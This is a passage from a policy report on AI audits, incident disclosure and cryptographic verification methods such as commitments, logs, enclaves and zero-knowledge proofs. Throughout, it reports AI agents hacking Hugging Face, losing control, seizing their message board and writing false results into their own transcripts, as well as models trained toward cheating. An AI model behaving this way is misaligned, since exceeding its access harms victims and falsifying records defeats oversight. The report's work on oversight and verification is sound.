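In New York, nobody can tell whether hiring has become fairer, because too few audits are public and no central collection of them exists. One employer told the Cornell researchers that, to comply with the law, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. The researchers think the law is most likely to help in this way, by making employers consider what their tools do. But the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and no law requires an audit of them.

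### Lessons for frontier developers

| | Hiring tools in New York City | Large platforms in the EU | Frontier developers in Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | In practice, the employer decides | The Commission publishes a list | Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue |
| What the auditor judges | Impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with each duty | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
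| Pass mark | None | Left largely to auditors and companies | "Substantial" compliance |
| What outsiders can test themselves | Very little | What the service shows to different users | Released models only |

The clearest lesson is that somebody other than the company should decide who has to publish. Because the European Commission has a list of who must publish, everyone could see in 2025 that two of the 23 audits were missing. In New York, companies decide for themselves whether they have to publish, so the public could learn almost nothing from the 373 missing audits. The state laws on frontier AI are closer to the European model, but a developer's computing power isn't public, so it will sometimes be unclear whether a developer is covered. Incident reports could have the same problem as New York's audits, because developers decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

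Another weakness of the New York law is that an employer can pay for an audit, dislike the result and keep it to itself. A law could easily prevent this by requiring the auditor to file a copy with the regulator. Illinois leaves publication to the developer, but there are so few developers that people should notice if one publishes nothing.

Someone also has to read the reports carefully. This should be easier for frontier AI, where an agency might receive ten audits a year and could check each one in depth if it could hire people able to understand them. But with so few developers, one company's bad year could look like a trend, whereas researchers could see whether the average impact ratio in hiring was rising if thousands of employers published theirs every year.

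New York's formula is a poor template for frontier AI because the field has no measure as well established as the impact ratio. An auditor can calculate that ratio from a list of applicants in an afternoon, but there is no accepted measure of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, and any test written into law now would soon be out of date. It would make more sense to standardize reporting first, by requiring every developer to give the same basic details of each test, even while experts disagree about what result is good enough. This would avoid some of the confusion in the DSA reports.

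The DSA's timetable would also be too slow for AI models. Google's second audit covered the year to May 31, 2025, and the reports from that round came out around the end of November, when some of what the auditor had examined was almost 18 months old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about two months after GPT-5.6, so a yearly audit on the DSA's schedule would often describe models that most customers had stopped using.

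Audits of hiring tools and social media differ most from audits of frontier models in how much of the evidence is safe to release. Publishing the number of women a hiring tool rejected doesn't endanger anyone, and a researcher can study TikTok by opening an account. The most important results for frontier models may include working methods of attack, or concern models that no outsider can use.

ChatGPT will soon provide a more direct test. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks, pay for an audit and publish both. Simulated users should work well for auditing ChatGPT. An auditor could pose as a 14-year-old asking about extreme diets, or as someone in distress after several hours of conversation. But the designation applies to a service that the European public uses, so it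 would not have required an audit of the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face.

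## Why do developers withhold information?

No broad American rule requires AI developers to tell the public about a model's dangerous behavior before it causes concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). State and European rules cover some of these cases, but much disclosure is still voluntary. Developers often have a good reason to withhold some information, but they tend to withhold more than that reason justifies.

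### Trade secrets and competition

Developers have a reason to keep training methods secret, because a rival can copy a method for much less than it cost to invent. The advantage of having a better method is worth even more if AI helps to build the next AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as a plan to use AI in this way and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

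Investigators also need to know about training. OpenAI traced its agents' attack on Hugging Face partly to training that had rewarded cheating, yet it cut a passage about the research model's training from the outside investigators' report.

Other withheld facts have little commercial value. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power in 2025, although knowing the supplier wouldn't help anyone build a better model. IBM does disclose such facts, but it isn't competing to build the most capable models and has less to lose from disclosure.

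*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share different information with different audiences. Only governments would learn how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about test results, incidents and safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute such information to receive any. Deciding who should receive what is hard, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Governments would also need staff who understand the material and systems that protect it from spies, and the public would still see very little of it.

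### Details that would help attackers

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. If OpenAI had published the agents' records immediately, criminals could have used the same weaknesses before the victims fixed them.

The danger of publishing details usually shrinks once the victims have made repairs. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it ended. Some facts are safe to publish from the start, such as the number of incidents and how long staff took to notice them.

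A sensible rule would require developers to publish those basic facts at once and the technical details by a fixed date, perhaps 90 days later, as is common in software security. Some weaknesses can't be repaired, however. If a prompt extracts weapons instructions from a model that anyone can download, it will keep working on every copy. The rule could let an outside expert extend the deadline in such cases, but readers would then have to trust the expert's judgement.

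### Users' privacy

Developers may withhold records to protect people's privacy. A chatbot's logs may contain confessions, medical questions and other people's names, and records of an attack can be just as sensitive. California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents accessed employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. If that is true, publishing everything the agents copied would expose those employees again.

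Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold totals than to withhold the conversations themselves. Larch, the invented chatbot company, could report 35 unsafe replies in 5,000 conversations without releasing any of the conversations. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations, which shows that companies can do this on a large scale.

Totals for small groups can still identify people. Larch could leave out any group with fewer than ten unsafe replies, but this might hide a serious problem in a language that few of its customers use. New York's hiring audits have a similar gap. Vetted experts could read the excluded cases on Larch's premises, which would protect users better than publication but would take more staff time.

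### Staff time and overlapping rules

From January 2027, a large developer could have to report the same incident to three states and the EU, with different deadlines, and the White House wants to be told immediately. The engineers who have the information needed for these reports may also be trying to stop the AI agents.

The financial cost is small for a large company. Companies have better reason to complain about the conflicting deadlines, because they must do the most work in the first few days, when they know least.

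Governments could accept a common form, with a short first notice and later updates. Kolt and colleagues point out that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may need different information, so somebody would have to send each part to the right office. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and they might settle on the narrowest definition.

### Release schedules

METR's latest review of Anthropic's models appeared nearly four months after the date it assessed. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, a review that slow would appear after two newer models had been released. A developer could reasonably object to delaying a launch for a review that will soon be out of date.

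Developers set their own release schedules. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did poorly in safety tests. Competition makes such delays expensive, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down by itself.

A rule requiring every developer to publish a full report before releasing a model would spread the burden among rivals. It would also delay useful products and safety repairs. An exception for urgent repairs would help, but companies would be tempted to put new features in the same update.

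### Legal exposure

A useful incident report explains what staff knew, when they knew it and why they didn't stop, which is the same information anyone suing the company wants.

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test, alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and asks for a court order rather than damages. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The complaint also cites a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit."

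California filed its own suit on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The state wants $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, but if the court counted one for each person misled, and found a million such people, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces. That complaint has some merit if rivals had similar incidents and admitted to fewer of them.

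### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC began its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 14 it sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Its lawyers can use these to compare what a company promised with what its staff knew.

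In an earlier investigation of ChatGPT, the FTC asked OpenAI for everything it had told people about its products' limits and risks, according to FKKS's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. A published warning can help a company by showing that it told customers about a danger, but it can also prove that the company knew of the danger and kept selling the product.

Developers may withhold information if they conclude that reporting their own problems brings trouble. Anthropic had itself reported its model's false visa applications to the government, and on October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that Anthropic had warned of significant costs, changes to its models' design and disproportionate government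 scrutiny. The timing is weak evidence that disclosure brings trouble, because Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face. The FTC hasn't publicly explained what prompted the investigation.

Withholding information didn't keep OpenAI out of court either. When Florida's attorney general asked a court for an order against the company in September, the request cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, some undisclosed. Fifteen states demanded more openness from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

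Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns reassuring statements. The state says the company told the public that it tested its models under strict control when it didn't. A cautious lawyer might now advise a company to publish neither promises nor failures, so punishing false statements works best when companies also have a duty to publish something.

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe important risks, and investors can sue over serious omissions. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) says the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and wants a second document written for the public. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger despite its length. Still, it shows that companies can write about their own risks in detail when leaving them out could be expensive.

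### Should the law protect companies that report early?

A safe harbor would limit the legal consequences for companies that report incidents to the authorities. The White House's AI task force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead that task force while his agency investigates Anthropic and OpenAI. Leniency from federal agencies would not by itself stop California, or someone injured by a model, from suing.

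Supporters of safe harbors expect them to make companies report sooner and more frankly. GovAI wants governments to try them, and Kolt and colleagues would combine them with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. Some evidence comes from medicine, where most physicians in one survey said such protection would make them report more. But people don't always act as they say they will in surveys, and few American railroads joined the confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's.

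The objection to a safe harbor is that injured people could lose evidence or their right to compensation. Suppose a man dies after Larch's chatbot gives him dangerous advice, and Larch admits in its incident report that its staff had known about the faulty filter for two months. His family's options would depend on what the safe harbor covered.

| What the law protects | What Larch gains | What the family could still do |
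|---|---|---|
| Larch's name in public versions of the report | Less damage to its reputation | Sue, if they discover that Larch was responsible |
| Larch from government fines | A lower penalty | Sue and use the report |
| The report from use in court | Freedom to discuss its mistakes | Sue, using the original logs and employees' testimony |
| Larch from all liability for the incident | Protection from both fines and damages | Nothing against Larch |

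Protecting the report but not the original records looks like the best compromise. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 similarly protects reports that hospitals send to designated safety organizations, but not patients' medical records. The family would still be worse off, because their lawyers might have to pay experts to reconstruct from the logs what Larch had already explained in a few pages.

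The protection should also apply only if Larch reports on time, preserves its logs, repairs the filter and does not lie. Without a rule on preserving logs, a company could put its admissions in a protected report and delete the records that supported them. Since nobody knows how much more AI companies would report with this protection, a trial with an end date makes more sense than a permanent law.

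### The incentive not to look

A law that requires companies to disclose only the flaws they know about can penalize the company that looks hardest for flaws, because companies can't disclose what they haven't found.

Suppose Larch and a rival, Alder, each sell a chatbot with 40 serious flaws. Larch tests widely and finds 30, while Alder barely tests and finds two. Both companies repair and disclose everything they find, which leaves Larch with ten flaws and Alder with 38. Readers who see only the disclosures may conclude that Larch is 15 times as dangerous.

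Alder also saves money by not disclosing flaws. Suppose each disclosed flaw costs a company $200,000 in lost business and legal fees. Each flaw left in place causes $500,000 of harm, but the company bears only $50,000 of that. The companies and figures are invented.

| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws left | Cost of testing | Total cost to the company | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 30 | 10 | $1 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
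| Alder, barely testing | 2 | 38 | $0.1 million | $2.4 million | $19 million |
| Alder, with a minimum testing duty | 24 | 16 | $0.8 million | $6.4 million | $8 million |

In the last row, the law requires both companies to run a common set of tests, which finds 24 of the flaws. Alder's advantage falls from $5.1 million to $1.1 million, and the published totals of 30 and 24 flaws are much less misleading. The six extra flaws Larch found still add to its costs. If the law let Larch report those six confidentially, without harm to its reputation or legal position, its total cost would fall to $6.3 million, slightly less than Alder's. The public would learn less about Larch, but Larch would no longer have a financial reason to cut back its testing.

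If a minimum duty relies on a known set of tests, companies can prepare for them, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Smaller developers may also find the tests expensive. Companies should publish how much testing they did, since two flaws found in 10,000 hours suggest a safer system than two found in 100 hours.

The lawsuits show why a company might worry about finding and reporting problems. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, and California put the number in its complaint. A company that never searched its logs would have had no number to report. But ignorance isn't a complete defense, because the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for warning signs it "ignored or missed." OpenAI also kept testing GPT-6.1 Astra and acted on a bad result, though it was under intense public scrutiny at the time.

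IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the paper by Kolt and colleagues, describes another way to keep companies from backing out after bad news. Developers would promise in advance to share information and pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. If they left early, they would lose the rest. A deposit large enough to matter to a rich company could be too large for a startup.

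### Do disclosure rules protect the largest companies?

Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. The worry is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is the same for small companies as for large ones. Fifty thorough incident reports would cost $630,000, which is 0.003% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year but 12.6% for one that takes in $5 million. A large company might welcome a reporting rule if it hurt smaller competitors more.

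The state laws' heaviest duties begin only above $500 million in yearly revenue, so they don't apply to a typical startup, which removes most of this objection. A company just under the threshold might have a reason to stay there, but legislators could weaken that incentive by phasing in the duties.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, though, because many small developers with far less than $500 million in revenue could cause harm. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to run in unconstrained environments.

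A small developer could have far fewer obligations than a large one without being fully exempt. It might have to send a short notice when its model hurts someone or breaks into another organization's computers, while only large developers would have to write full frameworks and pay for audits. If each notice cost about $250, as a crash report does, a startup with four such incidents in a year would spend $1,000 reporting them.

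## How can outsiders check evidence that must stay secret?

Outsiders can check secret evidence by sending a few trusted people to look at it. They can also use mathematical methods and special computer chips to confirm a fact without revealing the material behind it. Every method requires the public to trust somebody, but the technical ones can reduce how much trust is needed.

### Letting a few people look

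Suppose Larch, the invented chatbot company, uses tiered disclosure for a 20-page report on its faulty filter. It might publish four pages covering the number of unsafe replies, the dates and the repair. Experts could also read the conversations, and officials could learn which managers approved the release. The public has to trust the experts to speak up if the four pages are misleading, and the experts have to trust that officials received the same report they did. Larch should therefore write one report and black out parts of it for each audience, because separate versions could contradict each other.

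A company can protect its secrets well by letting experts read files only on its premises, without taking copies, but an expert who thinks of a new question a month later can't go back to the files. There may also be far too much to read, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarize material that is too sensitive to share. The public would then have to trust the AI as well, and the AI readers in the OpenAI investigation made mistakes.

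If a company delays publication until a fixed deadline, the public has to take its word only until then. Readers still need to know that nobody rewrote the document in the meantime.

A redaction statement requires the public to rely on the assessor's judgement of what mattered, and METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective in its pilot with four companies. A statement would be more useful if it also gave the number of cuts, their length, their subjects and who asked for them. If readers learned, for example, that 30 of 40 cuts concerned a company's monitoring, they would at least know what to ask about.

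### Fixing a test plan before revealing it

A commitment lets a company prove later that it wrote something earlier, without showing it to anyone in between. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

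Suppose Larch writes a test plan on March 2 with a threshold of 0.5%. It publishes only the plan's fingerprint that day and the plan itself after the test. Anyone can then compute the published plan's fingerprint and compare it with the one from March 2. If Larch had raised the threshold to 1.5% in between, the fingerprints wouldn't match. An outside body could use this method to hold a record of Larch's threshold without being able to read it.

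A fingerprint alone doesn't hide a short message. If the file contained only a threshold, a rival could compute the fingerprints of 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 10%, and find the right one within 100 tries. Larch therefore adds a long random number before computing the fingerprint. It publishes C = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, m is the plan and r is the random number. It keeps m and r secret until it reveals the plan.

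Larch could still cheat by publishing fingerprints of ten plans, with thresholds from 0.5% to 5%, and later revealing only a plan that its chatbot passed. An outside register could prevent this by accepting only one plan per test and listing every plan that a company never revealed.

A developer can also commit to a model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test.

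Commitments also strengthen the older methods. If Larch published the fingerprint of its full incident report on the first day, readers could confirm 90 days later that the text hadn't changed. If it committed to each paragraph separately, a court could order it to reveal one blacked-out paragraph and check that the paragraph belonged to the original.

### Logs that expose later changes

An append-only log extends this idea to records that keep growing. If the log has eight entries, a computer takes the fingerprint of each, joins the fingerprints in pairs and takes the fingerprint of each pair, which leaves four. It repeats the pairing to get two, then one, called the root. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) explains that a change to any entry changes the root. A company can therefore publish the root and keep the entries private.

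The company can show an auditor that an entry belongs to the log by revealing that entry and one neighboring fingerprint at each level. This takes three fingerprints for a log of eight entries and 27 for a log of 80 million. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes. The company can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in their original order.

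Logs like these already protect the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a similar log for AI that would record how a model's datasets and weights changed at each stage of its lifecycle.

Someone outside the company has to keep the roots. Otherwise the company could rebuild the whole log, or show a regulator and an auditor different roots. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticizes CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service, for this reason. CloudTrail can reveal altered logs, but its users have to trust Amazon, so it doesn't help them in a dispute with Amazon.

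The agents in the Hugging Face investigation had taken control of their message board before OpenAI copied it. If outsiders had held hourly copies of the roots, investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the messages from before the takeover. The roots would not have exposed the false results that agents wrote into their own transcripts, because they only show whether an entry changed after it was logged.

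### Chips that vouch for a test

When an auditor tests a private model, both the auditor and the company have secrets to protect. If the auditor sends its test questions through the company's ordinary service, the company can read them, and they might accidentally end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

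A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. It lets the company and the auditor bring their secrets together:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate, so anyone can recognize that chip's signature.
2. The company and the auditor agree on the software that will run the test, and each computes its fingerprint.
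3. When the enclave starts, the chip takes the fingerprint of the software it has actually loaded and signs it. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. Only then does the company send its weights and the auditor its questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

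*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version built with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic replies. In their design, the enclave publishes the result in a public log, and customers later receive signed evidence that the model answering them is the one that was tested. An audit of one version would then no longer lend credibility to a different version that the company had switched to.

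The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At 500 tokens per conversation, Larch's test of 4,000 conversations would take nearly 13 days and cost $116, instead of under three hours and $2.40. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Most of the remaining increase came from using ordinary processors, because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics processors. The researchers also had to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

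Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on up to eight of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, badly configured ones by 30% to 40%, and training by 10% to 13%. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

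In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test of one organization's private commercial model on another's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues say that lawyers and code reviewers now cause more delay than the hardware.

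The design protects both sides as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire. But in this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Many of the paper's authors work for Google. The pilot is good evidence that two organizations can run a test this way, but weaker evidence that Google couldn't have cheated.

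According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation might also show that a company didn't train on a forbidden dataset, or that it stayed below a limit on computing power. But attackers can sometimes extract secrets from a protected chip by measuring its power use or timing. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an auditor could repeat a test on several manufacturers' chips. A forger would then have to defeat every chip, but the weights would be easier to steal because breaking any one chip would be enough.

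### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct while keeping some of the numbers in it secret. In an example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a bank proves that its credit scores came from an approved model. The auditor learns only whether the bank is "compliant" or "non compliant". The public has to trust the mathematics and the program that carries it out, but not a chip manufacturer.

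These proofs work because checking an answer can take much less effort than computing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in the usual way takes a trillion small multiplications. To check the answer, an auditor can multiply it by a random list of 10,000 numbers, then multiply the second original table by the same list and the first table by the result. If the answer is right, the two final lists will match. This check takes 300 million small multiplications. If the auditor draws each random number from two billion possibilities, a wrong answer has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

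For this simple check, the auditor would have to see the tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company commits to the weights and every intermediate number, then answers random questions about these values without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck that can verify a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds of questions. A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce, because the company has to account for every step of the model's calculation.

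The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a model more than four times as large in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The two systems ran on different hardware, and Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights and handles a much larger model.

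| System | Largest model | Reported speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | The time covers only the main operations |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32.5 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Proofs gradually reveal the weights |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second | By default, each proof checks one token of a reply |

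Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is too slow for every chatbot reply but could be practical for an audit. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving 4,000 test conversations of that length would cost $256 and take a little over four days on one graphics processor. But Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights, so Larch could run only about five such tests. Sable is better suited to models whose weights are already public.

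A proof covers only the exact calculation the company commits to. Sable uses whole-number arithmetic, and its version of the model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Larch would have to give its customers the whole-number version, or the proof would apply to a slightly different chatbot from the one they use.

Anthropic's FlashProve is meant to prove to users which model answered them. Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help check whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development. It tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg, who works for a company with a rival system, points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

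### What a random sample can miss

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this to proofs by committing to a model's whole calculation and then proving only some of its layers. It tested the method on models with up to 70 billion weights. An auditor can do the same with a company's records by having the company commit to all of them and then checking a random sample.

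Suppose 1% of Larch's records are false and an auditor draws 300 at random. Each draw has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Checking 300 records works almost equally well for an archive of 100,000 or 10 million. The share of false records matters much more than the archive's size. If only 0.1% are false, the chance of finding one among 300 records falls to 26%, and the auditor needs to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

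The calculation fails if Larch chooses the sample, because Larch can hand over 300 genuine records and the auditor will have no chance of finding a false one. Larch could also cheat if it learned the auditor's choice early enough to correct those 300 records. To prevent both, Larch should first publish the root of its log, after which it can't change any entry unnoticed. A public lottery draw could then determine which records the auditor reads.

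The randomness used to pick records has to come from outside the company. If a program picked them using the log's root, Larch could keep adding meaningless entries, each producing a new root and a new selection, until the selection missed every false record. About 5% of selections would miss them all, so this trick, which cryptographers call grinding, would take about 20 tries on average.

Sampling also can't find events that Larch never logged. If its software failed to record 1% of conversations, the auditor could read every entry without noticing that any were missing. A second source might reveal the gap, as the agents' message board did for METR and Redwood's investigators. If billing records showed a million conversations and the log contained 990,000, Larch would have to explain the missing 10,000.

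Finally, a false record may look genuine. If the auditor recognizes only one false record in five, each draw has a 0.2% chance of exposing one, and the chance of exposing at least one in 300 draws falls from 95% to 45%. If the forgeries are perfect, the chance is zero. The auditor can improve the odds by comparing records with something the forger didn't control, for instance by rerunning a recorded command to see whether it gives the recorded result.

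### A valid check of the wrong test

Larch's June test could have passed every check in this section. A commitment would have shown that Larch set its 0.5% threshold in advance, an enclave could have confirmed that the test was run on the real chatbot, and a log would have revealed any later change to the results. The test still badly understated the rate of unsafe replies to customers, because its conversations were much shorter than some real ones.

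The gap can be much larger if a company sees the test data before it commits to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid proof can certify over 99% accuracy on an auditor's data for a model that scores below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The paper recommends test data that is independent of the model and its training. Larch's new conversations in June would probably have met that standard, but they were still too short. People in distress sometimes talk to a chatbot for hours, and Larch could not have learned that from a proof or a chip.
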